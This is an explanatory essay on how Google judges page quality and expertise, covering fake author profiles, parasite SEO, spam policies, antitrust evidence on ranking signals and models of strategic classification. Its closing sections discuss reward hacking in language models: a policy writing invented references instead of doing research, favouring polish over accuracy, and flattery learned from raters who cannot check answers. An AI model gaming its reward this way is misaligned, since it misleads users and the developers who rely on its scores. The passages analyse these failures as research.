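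This is good advice, and it makes a rater's job harder than that of an annotator who reads two answers and picks one. But it mostly has raters judge whether a medical page's publisher is reputable instead of whether the page is correct. In one worked example, Google cites a Wikipedia statement that the Cleveland Clinic is among the top four American hospitals and concludes that users can trust the medical information on its site. That information is probably reliable, but the conclusion covers thousands of pages that the rater hasn't read and may not be qualified to judge. Google does tell raters to give harmful falsehoods the Lowest rating even when the source looks official, but it asks them to research claims only "to the extent the task time allows".

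### What "not a ranking factor" means

Google uses ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work and to give those systems examples of good and bad results. A page's rating doesn't change its position in search results, even if that rating is Lowest.

Google also says E-E-A-T is not itself a ranking factor. Ryan Jones, a search marketer and former rater, reports that statement by Google's Danny Sullivan in Search Engine Land's *Debunking common Google E-E-A-T misconceptions*, and explains that Google has no E-E-A-T score to raise. The standard describes, in words a person can apply, what Google wants its automated signals to detect. Those signals can measure quite different things, such as links from prominent sites.

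Engineers fit some signals partly to rater labels, as HJ Kim told the government's lawyers in the antitrust case, so Jones overstates his point when he adds that raters "aren't training the algorithm".

A sign of expertise could therefore affect rankings without being a ranking factor. Suppose a proposed change happens to favour health pages with a "medically reviewed by" label. Raters compare the results of 300 health searches and prefer the new results in 170 of them, partly because the labels impress them. The change also does well in the other tests, and Google launches it. Pages with the label now rank higher, including those with invented reviewers. It is not known whether this has ever happened. Google tells raters to check a site's reputation elsewhere, which makes it less likely if they have time to do so.

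### Why publishers added author boxes anyway

Search marketers treated the standard as a list of things to put on a page. According to Jones, the usual advice is to add author biographies, say that an expert has reviewed the article, show contact details, and get links from authorities or link to them. Linking to authorities can be as simple as adding a list of references.

Some of the advice confused Google's instructions to raters with its rules for ranking. Two weeks after Google added "experience", Tweedy (2022), in *Google adds “Experience” to its content quality guidelines*, told marketers that they "must now infuse this throughout their content" to win top positions. The HOTH, a company that sells SEO services, attributed the new wording in the raters' handbook to the Helpful Content Update of December 2022, which was a change to Google's ranking system.

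Publishers also copied one another. Sullivan gave the example of travel sites that all have a sidebar with a smiling author. Montti, who reported the remark, thinks publishers see what ranks well and assume Google must want it. If well-established health sites have both many links and a medical reviewer, their pages will rank well and carry reviewer labels even if the labels have no effect. A new site that copies the label doesn't gain the links.

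Even a sceptical publisher had reason to add the signs. If an author box cost $10 and the publisher saw only a 5 per cent chance that it would bring a better ranking worth $1,000, the expected net gain would still be $40. Readers may also notice the box even if Google ignores it. Jones thinks almost everything in the standard E-E-A-T advice is good for users, who like to know that a doctor wrote or checked a medical article.

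### Evidence and folklore about rankings

Many publishers believe that signs of expertise, such as author boxes, improve rankings because they changed a page and saw it rise. This is weak evidence because Google changes its ranking system so often. It made more than a dozen further adjustments in the ten weeks after Panda, and said some sites were wrongly blaming Panda for their effects. In 2022 it made more than 4,725 improvements to Search, or about 13 a day. A publisher who adds an author box in March and gains traffic in April can't tell whether the box was responsible.

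A fair test would add author boxes to a random half of, say, 400 similar pages, change nothing else, and compare the two halves some months later. None of the marketers' advice above is based on such a test. The evidence for links is better because it includes both Google's public statements and Kim's interview.

Google's denial also deserves some weight, though the company would have reason to discourage fake author boxes even if they worked. Jones offers two arguments for believing it. Sites mark up their authors in so many ways that a program would struggle to extract the names reliably, and any names it did extract would be unverified claims by the publisher. Google once supported a tag, rel=author, for identifying a page's author in its code, and Jones recalls that many marketers abused it. He guesses that Google identifies authoritative sites mainly through links and clicks in aggregate.

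Author boxes and reviewer labels probably have little or no direct effect on rankings. An indirect effect is more plausible, because readers who trust a page may be more willing to link to it.

### Invented authors

Writers used aliases before generative AI. A former soldier who wrote for Demand Media in 2010 used a Scandinavian-sounding name without explaining why. Language models and image generators later made it easy to invent a biography and photo to go with a false name.

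In an early example of a byline concealing machine authorship, the technology site CNET published 77 machine-generated articles about personal finance, a standard YMYL topic, under the name "CNET Money Staff" (Bauder, 2023, *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*). Readers had to click on the byline to learn that software was involved. CNET discussed the experiment after other publications exposed it in the winter of 2022–23, and several of the articles needed corrections.

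On 27 November 2023 the website Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by authors Futurism couldn't identify. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a profile saying that he "has spent much of his life outdoors". Futurism found his portrait on a website that sells AI-generated faces. After Futurism asked the magazine about this, all the authors with AI-generated portraits disappeared from the magazine's site.

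Sports Illustrated said the articles came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce, and ended the partnership. In a statement published by Awful Announcing, the magazine admitted that AdVon had writers use pen names, supposedly to protect their privacy. It denied, based on AdVon's assurances, that AI had written the articles, but an unnamed person at the magazine told Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. The false identities are well established, but whether AI wrote any of the text is disputed.

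Ortiz's profile claimed the kind of first-hand experience that Google had added to its standard less than a year before the exposure. This may be a coincidence, since a review of camping equipment is more persuasive if its author seems to camp. Bauder reports no evidence that anyone wrote the profile with Google's raters in mind or that it improved the reviews' rankings.

Search marketers have since described similar fakes as a general practice. Jones writes that as soon as his colleagues started recommending author profiles, spammers began inventing authors for AI-generated articles and adding claims of expert review. Practical Ecommerce's *Google’s EEAT Done Right* reports "EEAT optimization" services and tactics that involve fake authors, biographies and experience. Both accounts come from people in the trade, and neither includes figures on how common the fakes are.

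### Telling raters to look for fakes

On 23 January 2025 Google expanded its instructions to raters from 170 pages to 181, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Updated Raters Guidelines Target Fake EEAT Content* compared the two versions and found new examples of deception, including AI-generated articles with made-up author profiles, authors who falsely claim to be medical professionals, and product recommendations based on tests that never took place. Google tells raters to give these pages the Lowest rating.

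A rater who suspects an author is invented can search for the name, look for the same portrait elsewhere or check whether the supposed employer exists. These checks work well for a famous magazine, whose writers ought to have left some trace, but less well for a small site. Google rightly tells raters that small sites and ordinary people often have no reputation to find, and that its absence is neither good nor bad. An invented author on an obscure site may therefore look the same as an honest unknown one. TrustRank had a similar problem in 2004, when new honest sites and spam sites without links both scored zero.

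Reviewer labels are even harder to check. If the named doctor exists, a rater can confirm that she is a doctor but can't tell from the page whether she read the article.

Identifying a fake author also doesn't remove the page from search results. Google adds the Lowest rating to its measurements and examples, but the page loses its position only if engineers then find an automated signal that separates it from honest pages. The new instructions are therefore good evidence that Google considered fake authors a problem worth measuring, but weak evidence that its ranking system could detect them.

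### Whether a public standard helps the fakers

Google's published standard gave dishonest publishers a list of things to imitate, and Jones's account of what spammers did is consistent with this. But he traces the fakes to advice from marketers who had misread the standard as a set of ranking rules. People also invent experts for reasons unrelated to search. Health Insider's Dr Pierce, for example, reached her readers through advertisements.

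Honest publishers needed the information too. Site owners who lost their traffic to Panda had no other way to learn what Google objected to, and merging ten thin articles into one useful one helps readers even if it doesn't improve rankings. The evidence is again mostly testimony, and nobody in the argument has figures for invented authors or real improvements before and after Google published its standards.

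The answer probably varies with the item on the list. A publisher can't fake removing advertisements or correcting spelling, because those changes are themselves the improvements. But it can add the words "medically reviewed by" for free instead of paying a doctor perhaps $200 for a review, and readers see the same label either way.

Both sides could be right even about the label. Suppose ten of 100 health sites employ a medical reviewer and say so. After Google publishes its standard, twenty more sites hire a reviewer and another twenty invent one. Readers now have 30 properly reviewed sites instead of ten, but the label, which used to be true on every site that displayed it, is false on 20 of the 50 that now do.

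## Mass-produced pages and borrowed reputations, 2018 to 2025

A publisher doesn't need to invent an expert if it can put its page on a site that people already trust. Google says in its current spam policies that it generally presumes a page, even a new one, to match the quality of the other pages on its domain. Some presumption like this is hard to avoid, because a new page has no links or clicks and the site's record is the best evidence a search engine has.

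The presumption also makes it worth paying to publish on a site with a good record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page of casino reviews would get a quality score of 0.2 on its own site and 0.9 on a newspaper's, and that the higher ranking earns an extra $5,000 a month in commissions. The reviewer and the newspaper can split that money without improving the page. The newspaper's own score would barely change. If it has 100,000 pages that average 0.9 and adds 50 that deserve 0.2, its average falls to 0.8997.

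Search marketers call this "parasite SEO", and Google calls it *site reputation abuse*. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. Spammers can also buy a site's expired domain to use its reputation. They were already buying expired domains for their links in the early 2000s, and Google's recent examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

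Other publishers filled their own sites with large numbers of pages, which language models had made very cheap to produce. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist" he had carried out for the startup Causal. He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, reports Ward's claim of 3.6 million visits, but also that Causal's traffic fell from roughly 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000 by mid-December. It isn't clear whether Google's automated systems or its staff caused the drop, which came before Google rewrote its rule on generated text in March 2024.

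### The helpful content system

Google (2022) announced its *helpful content system* in August of that year. A machine-learning classifier identifies content that seems to have little value. A site with a relatively large amount of it gets a worse site-wide signal, and the effect grows with the amount. As under Panda, the signal hurts the site's good pages as well as its weak ones, although other signals can still lift the good pages. After a site deletes its weak pages, the classification may take months to go away.

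Google again published questions for publishers to ask themselves. Some are about the reader's experience, but others are about motives, such as whether the publisher took up a subject mainly to get search traffic. A classifier can't observe motives. Google cared about them because content made for search traffic correlates strongly with content that searchers find unsatisfying, so the motive is itself a proxy for dissatisfaction.

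Because the signal depended on how much of a site was unhelpful, it would hardly have affected the newspaper with the casino reviews, which made up only 50 of its 100,050 pages, or 0.05 per cent. A reviewer with 50 weak pages on a site of 60 therefore had a new reason to move them to a newspaper's site.

Honest publishers could also lose traffic through misclassification. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sites are mostly unhelpful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 bad sites and 450 good ones, so a third of the flagged sites are good. Google's announcement gave no real error rates, but Google did say that the classification is not a manual action, which would come with a notice and a chance to ask for reconsideration. The owner of a wrongly flagged site would have had to guess which pages to delete and then wait.

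### A year of product reviews

By then many people were complaining that search results were getting worse, but the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, looked for better evidence in product reviews, which often contain *affiliate links* that earn the publisher a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. The researchers compiled 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, and analysed 6.6 million results. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the study effectively compares two rankings.

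As a baseline, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that searches a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages and ranks them by their words.

| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that were reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

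Only 2.35 per cent of the 200 million pages in the collection had affiliate links, but that is a poor comparison because most web pages aren't about products. ChatNoir's 18 per cent is a better one, though ChatNoir also found fewer reviews, perhaps just because it was worse at answering the query. The researchers also consider another explanation, that publishers optimise their pages for Google and Bing and nobody optimises for ChatNoir.

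Pages near the top of Google's results had more affiliate links. For most of the year, each position further down had about 0.2 fewer links on average, or roughly four fewer between the first result and the twentieth. The correlation between position and the average number of links was −0.99, but each data point is an average over a huge number of pages. The number of links on a single page is a weak predictor of where it will rank. These figures exclude pages with more than 40 affiliate links, many of which were spam.

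To assess the writing, the researchers used measures such as the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The best kettle is the best" has four different words out of six, a ratio of 0.67. Higher-ranked pages were longer, easier to read and more repetitive, and reviews with affiliate links had the lowest ratios. The researchers treat a low ratio as a sign of lower quality, but it is a weak one. Common words recur, so the ratio tends to fall as any text gets longer, even a good one. The researchers did not test whether the reviews gave good advice, though they cite a user study of medical websites in which people judged the more heavily optimised pages to be less expert.

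Two of the researchers also classified the sites that appeared most often. Of the 45 in Google's results, they classified one as an authentic review site, 14 as magazines, newspapers or similar publications, seven as review farms and four as spam. The rest were shops and social media. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the sites they classified, and mostly disagreed over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. Magazines were also the most common type of site to newly appear among the frequent ones, which the researchers took as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable publication is profitable. This fits the idea of borrowed reputation, although the study didn't establish who wrote those sections or whether the host's reputation caused them to rank.

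Google made eleven substantial ranking changes during the study, and several had visible effects. Spam sites tended to disappear within two weeks of an update. The largest drop came between the first two collections, when Google released a helpful content update and a product review update, so the study can't separate their effects. But affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates, and Bevendorff and colleagues describe a constant struggle in which Google's gains were mostly short-lived.

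Google replied that its results had improved during the study, and the paper reports the same. In the last two collections, the difference in affiliate links between the first and twentieth results shrank from about four to a little over one. Bing started out worse but improved more. Between February and August 2023 it cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70 per cent. Text became more repetitive on all three engines over the same period. The first data are from August 2022, so the study can't show whether Google was worse than it had been five or ten years earlier.

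### Three new policies in March 2024

On 5 March 2024 Google made the helpful content system part of its main ranking systems and announced three spam policies. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), *expired domain abuse* means buying a lapsed domain and filling it with nearly worthless content to rank. *Scaled content abuse* means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. *Site reputation abuse* means publishing third-party pages with little oversight so that they benefit from the host site's ranking signals.

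Google's older rule prohibited automatically generated content. In April 2022 its search advocate John Mueller still said that machine-written text broke the guidelines. The new rule applies to mass-produced pages whether people, software or both wrote them. Rijo explains that the old test had stopped working because a little human editing could disguise a model's text. But a page's purpose is harder to measure than its authorship, and Google has never said how many pages are too many. Google tells raters to look at several pages of a suspect site and to rate the content Lowest if it was mass-produced without adding value, even when they can't tell how the text was made.

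Google expected the changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40 per cent. It later reported a 45 per cent reduction, according to Exposure Ninja, a marketing agency. Google measured this itself, using its own definition of low quality, and the figure, like the 84 per cent it gave for Panda, doesn't count good pages that lost their rankings.

The site reputation policy ran into trouble sooner. At first, a newspaper could keep a coupon section in Google's results if it was closely involved in producing the section, for example by getting coupons directly from shops. This gave publishers one more thing to demonstrate. By November 2024 Google had reviewed cases involving licensing deals, part ownership and "white-label" suppliers, which produce pages for a publisher to run under its own name. It announced in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that no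 amount of involvement by the host would excuse a page placed there to exploit the host's ranking signals. It also said that it didn't simply accept a site's own account of how it produced its content. Freelance articles and affiliate links were still allowed.

### Enforcement and the dispute in Europe

Google's staff enforced the rule case by case, and Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2024 that Google had not yet automated it. Forbes Advisor was one of the best-known publishers to receive a penalty, according to Website Builder Expert's *Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy Update*. In January 2025 the penalties reached Germany. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that a search for discount codes for Zalando, a clothing retailer, used to return many news websites, but their third-party coupon pages had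 vanished from the top results.

Publishers said this was costing them legitimate income. The Current reports that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained in April 2025. In November the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, after its monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The act obliges Google to give publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search results, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president, said she wanted to make sure publishers weren't losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry (Eunews, 2025).

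Google called the investigation misguided. It said that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied. It also said that many small publishers supported the policy.

This is the strongest official evidence that Google's measures against spam hurt legitimate publishers, but it doesn't show how many of them were blameless. "Content from commercial partners" covers both a carefully edited coupon section and a copied page about casinos. Small publishers also had reason to want the measures, since an independent coupon site loses visitors when a newspaper's rented page outranks it.

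Google partly gave way in August 2026. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), site reputation penalties no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they still apply everywhere else. Within the area, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. A Commission spokesman, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), welcomed "the repeal of this policy", which he said had unfairly penalised publishers. The change is weak evidence that Google thinks the policy was wrong, because it avoided a fine that could have reached 10 per cent of the company's global annual turnover.

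Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy. The difference between separation and a penalty matters most when Google makes a mistake. A good coupon section might score 0.7 alone and 0.9 with its host's reputation. Separation lowers its score by 0.2, whereas a penalty can remove it from view. A rented casino page that would score 0.2 alone does badly either way. But separation is a weaker deterrent, because the casino reviewer loses only the rent, just as the buyer of a link that Google ignores loses only the purchase price.

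According to Google's new guidance, its reviewers check whether the section's typography, design and quality match the rest of the site, whether it names a responsible author and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A copied article about CBD oil, with no author and no link from the publication's menus, will probably fail. No single factor decides the outcome, but a publisher can match the typography and add a menu link in an afternoon without improving the article.

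### What Google could measure

Court records from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over Google's search business, describe the automated signals better than Google's advice to publishers does. They include sworn testimony from 2023 and notes of two calls that Google engineers held with an expert witness in early 2025. The notes are less reliable than the testimony. At the time of the calls, the court was considering which data Google should share, so the engineers had reason to stress how easily a rival could copy their work.

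One important signal, Navboost, counts clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* reports that Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it as "just a big table" of searches and the clicks each page received for them. The table covers 13 months and can separate users by location and device. It can't help a page that nobody has clicked on, which is one reason a new page benefits so much from its host's reputation.

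*How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, which summarizes a Google search executive's testimony and related exhibits, shows why Google wanted clicks as well as human ratings. An internal presentation compared about a million ratings with about 100 billion clicks. The clicks showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title too low for searches beginning with "dr". Google's sample of 15,000 rated searches had only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data had about a million.

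Google still didn't rank pages simply by how likely people were to click on them, which the same presentation warned would promote clickbait. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak said clicks were easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for improving the user's experience. He gave the example of an early signal that compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google showed it. People tend to click on the top result, so the signal would have helped that result stay there even if the second was just as good. An engineer then developed a version that corrected for position.

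Google's measure of page quality is called Q*. The engineer HJ Kim described it as mostly a score for the site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes on Kim, he had started the page quality team about 17 years earlier, when content farms were becoming a serious problem. He said the score was still hugely important and that AI was making complaints about quality worse. In 2024 Google told publishers that its systems worked mainly on individual pages, with "some site-wide signals". The two accounts are compatible, since Google can rank pages one at a time and still use the same site score for thousands of them.

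Nayak also explained that each main signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of several raw signals, so doubling a raw signal adds the same amount whatever its starting value. If a page has 10,000 units of one signal and 10 of another, with equal weights, 10 more units of the second add as much as 10,000 more of the first. This limits the benefit of increasing a single signal. It also means that a spammer can gain the most by acquiring whatever the page lacks, which for a well-optimised casino page is usually a reputation.

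The human ratings produce a score called IS, for "information satisfaction". Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point, which he considered a significant loss. Trial slides published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) list ranking components that Google tunes on these ratings, including Navboost and the machine-learning systems RankBrain and DeepRank. One slide is titled "Teaching to the Test". Google acknowledged in documents from 2018 and 2021 that raters may not understand technical queries.

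Documents about Google's ranking system also leaked in 2024. Kim said they listed some of its components but didn't specify the curves and thresholds that determine what a component does. The leak is therefore better evidence of what Google chose to record than of how much any signal counted.

### Disclosure and hand-built signals

The court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 it decided that Google should share some of its data with competitors. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the plaintiffs had asked for the popularity and quality of every page in Google's index. The judge narrowed the request, but the final list still included a spam score for each page.

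In an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, objected that fighting spam depends on obscurity. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites, and a list of spam scores would show them which sites Google trusts.

Her example is convincing, because such a list would show spammers which reputations are worth stealing. But the data would go to approved competitors, and spammers would get it only through a leak or breach. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires those competitors to meet security standards, undergo audits and renew their approval every year. In the same affidavit, Reid also defended Google's commercial interest in keeping the data.

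The engineers preferred signals they could understand more because they were easier to fix than because of secrecy. During his call, Nayak searched for the expert witness's name and opened an internal tool that showed the ten results with a separate score for each main signal. He could pick any two results and see which signals put one above the other. If one signal has put a bad page on top, engineers can adjust that signal alone. Kim said Microsoft used complex machine-learned functions that were hard to repair, and he considered this difference a big advantage over Bing.

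Bevendorff and colleagues found more spam in Bing's results than in Google's. That is consistent with Kim's view, but Google may instead have had better spam filters or more staff. Kim was also describing a competitor's system from outside.

Nayak had made a similar argument under oath in 2023. He said handing all ranking to a deep-learning system would be risky because it would be "very hard to control". He thought DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but he would have struggled to say exactly what. As a compromise, Google broke DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals and used both together, which worked better. But in the 2025 call, Nayak said Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role.

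## What search history predicts for learned scores of expertise

Google kept revising its signals because publishers kept responding to them. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this situation, in which people know something about how they will be scored and can act on it. Their models leave out most of the complications of real search, but they show what makes a score easy to game, and that can be applied to reward models and quality filters.

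### A game between a scorer and the people it scores

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that a school could use this to select pupils only until parents found out and started buying books they didn't intend to read. The paper models this problem, now known as *strategic classification*, as a game between "Jury", who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so he makes the change whenever it costs less than 2.

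Jury can allow for this by raising the bar. Suppose a book costs 0.02 on the same scale, and the school wants families that owned at least 150 books to begin with. It sets the bar at 249. A family with 150 books buys 99 more for 1.98 and gets in. A family with 149 would need 100 more, which would cost the full 2, so it doesn't bother. The school gets exactly the families it wanted, but many of them had to buy books they won't read.

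The method depends on the price of a book. If each book cost 0.0002, the school would have to set the threshold at 10,149. If books were free, no threshold would work, because any family could meet it.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers had badly misjudged how hard it was for spammers to game the classifier. They don't consider secrecy a robust alternative, since outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

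### Gaming and improvement

Buying books doesn't make a child a better pupil, so every response in that game is gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates gaming from improvement by whether the response changes the quality the scorer cares about. Suppose a company prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. Applicants who respond to the rule improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers just happen to contribute more, the rule produces more contributions without more skill.

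The company's hiring data could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing scores that cause improvement is, in general, as hard as inferring cause and effect. A reward model solves an easier problem, since it learns only which features correlate with the answers people prefer.

References are mostly a result of careful research, and adding them doesn't make the research careful. But Miller and colleagues also show that rewarding an effect can produce improvement if the easiest way to get the effect is through its cause. A student who needs a reference has to find a book, and may read some of it. A language model can write a reference without any source, so the same reward can lead it to make up references instead of doing research.

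*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes a more hopeful case. A student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either mark. But if the teacher counts both marks equally and there are no diminishing returns, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3.

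Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Studying is then not the best choice under any weighting of the two marks.

Several signals together can therefore favour honest work, if honest work raises all of them and each must be faked separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. It could pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food would bring in both. Language models weaken this protection because one generated paragraph can cite a journal, use the right vocabulary and sound confident, so faking all three signals takes no more effort than faking one.

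### A worked example: the price of looking expert

Suppose a writer can put 8 units of effort into a page. Each unit of accuracy takes 4 units of effort and makes the page better. Each unit of apparent expertise, such as a biography or a confident tone, takes 1 and adds no quality. The scorer gives 3 points for each unit of accuracy and 1 for each unit of apparent expertise.

| Points for accuracy and appearance | Cost of a unit of appearance | Score if the writer buys only accuracy | Score if the writer buys only appearance |
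|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 80 |
| 41 and 1 | 0.1 | 82 | 80 |

In the first row, the writer puts all their effort into appearance, even though the scorer gives accuracy three times the weight. Accuracy takes four times as much effort, so writers will choose it only if it has more than four times the weight. If generated text cuts the effort needed for appearance to 0.1, accuracy needs more than 40 times the weight, so a scoring rule that used to encourage accuracy can stop doing so without being changed.

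The scorer also has to detect accuracy to reward it. If raters recognise accuracy only a quarter of the time, its average reward is a quarter of its nominal weight, so that weight has to exceed 160.

The writer's choice is all or nothing because each unit adds the same number of points. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar model to language models but assume diminishing returns. They also assume that the policy's behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on the developer's real goals. Suppose the developer values accuracy and polish equally, the reward model measures only polish, and the score and the real goals have equal influence. The policy then behaves as though polish were worth 1 and accuracy 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 80 per cent of its effort into polish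 and 20 per cent into accuracy, although the developer wanted an even split.

Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable whenever a score leaves out part of what matters. This follows fairly directly from their assumption of a fixed budget, under which more effort on one quality always leaves less for another. It isn't clear that a language model is limited in this way, since further training might improve accuracy and polish together. They also propose calculating the distortion before a model is released. To do so, a developer would have to separate accuracy from the appearance of accuracy in the reward model's scores, which is the original problem.

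### Scores that measure skill at gaming

Some publishers are much better at SEO than others, or more willing to do it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call this gaming ability. The signal a search engine uses mixes a site's real relevance with its owner's gaming ability. The more weight the engine puts on the signal, the more effort owners put into raising it.

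Suppose relevance and gaming ability are independent and each have a variance of 1. If the engine gives the signal a weight of b, the signal equals relevance plus b times gaming ability, and the engine estimates relevance as b times the signal. Its average squared error is then (1 − b)² + b⁴.

| How the engine sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
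| Takes the signal at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits to new data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the signal at face value is as bad as ignoring it. Refitting helps a great deal, but Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the engine should settle on a lower weight than refitting would give. That weight can be hard to keep. Once publishers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the new data will seem to justify 0.74, but raising the weight will encourage more gaming. In this example, though, most of the benefit comes from allowing for gaming at all.

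*Muddled Information* (2019) shows that higher stakes make a signal more informative about gaming ability and less informative about underlying quality. Search quality signals should therefore be least reliable for topics like loans and casinos, where a visitor is worth the most.

Gaming can also improve a ranking. *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* (Berman and Katona, 2013) models two sites competing for a single top result. The search engine measures their quality with some error, and each site can pay for SEO that raises its score without improving the page. If the better site also earns more from each visitor, it has reason to spend more on SEO, which corrects some of the engine's ranking errors. SEO makes the ranking worse if the worse site earns more per visitor, as a scam might.

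Adding advertisements to the model helps the better site even in the second case, as long as both sites can afford them and searching is easy. Visitors who land on the worse site leave and find the better one through its advertisement, so the top result is worth little to the worse site. This assumes that visitors recognise quality once they arrive, which may be reasonable for a shop but is a poor assumption for medical advice.

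### Six predictions

These predictions are this reference's own inference from the models and the history of search.

1. **Cheap features lose their value first.** Search engines had to stop trusting keywords before they had to worry much about links, which cost more to fake. Something similar has happened in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of an AI tool for writing cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Letters became better tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. This measures how employers reacted, so it is only indirect evidence about what a tailored letter still reveals. In reward models, length, headings and a confident tone should stop tracking quality early, and passing a hard test of working code should stop much later.

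2. **A fix moves gaming to the next cheapest feature.** Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake her income for 0.3 or fake her assets for 0.2. Getting caught costs her 2. If the lender catches 5 per cent of fakes, the expected costs of faking are 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so she fakes her assets. Suppose the lender then catches 40 per cent of fake assets but still only 5 per cent of fake incomes. Faking assets now costs 1.0, and she fakes her income instead. She earns the credential only when the lender checks both well enough. In reward training, a penalty for long answers should likewise increase some other cheap feature, unless accuracy has become the best way to score.

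3. **Scores inherit what raters cannot check.** Wang and Huang use this to explain flattery in language models. If raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will overvalue pleasing people. The gap between score and quality should therefore be wider for a question about cardiology than for one about arithmetic, even if the same people rate both.

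4. **A published standard or classifier helps imitators.** A written standard tells them what to imitate, and a classifier that anyone can run also lets them test each draft and keep the one with the highest score. Secrecy offers limited protection. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), earlier work on publishers who don't know the ranking function found a stable outcome in which they copy whatever ranked highest before. A policy doesn't need to see the reward model either, because training gives it the scores.

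5. **Lasting signals need outside checks or unavoidable costs.** The employers in Cui and colleagues' study turned to applicants' work histories, which are harder to produce on demand. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated a similar remedy for AI search, giving rewritten pages credit for facts that a language model could find in the original version. A page about earphones gained credit for stating the battery life but none for calling the product "industry-leading". This worked better than penalties alone. It can't catch a battery life that was false in the original, however, so the check has to reach beyond the publisher's own text.

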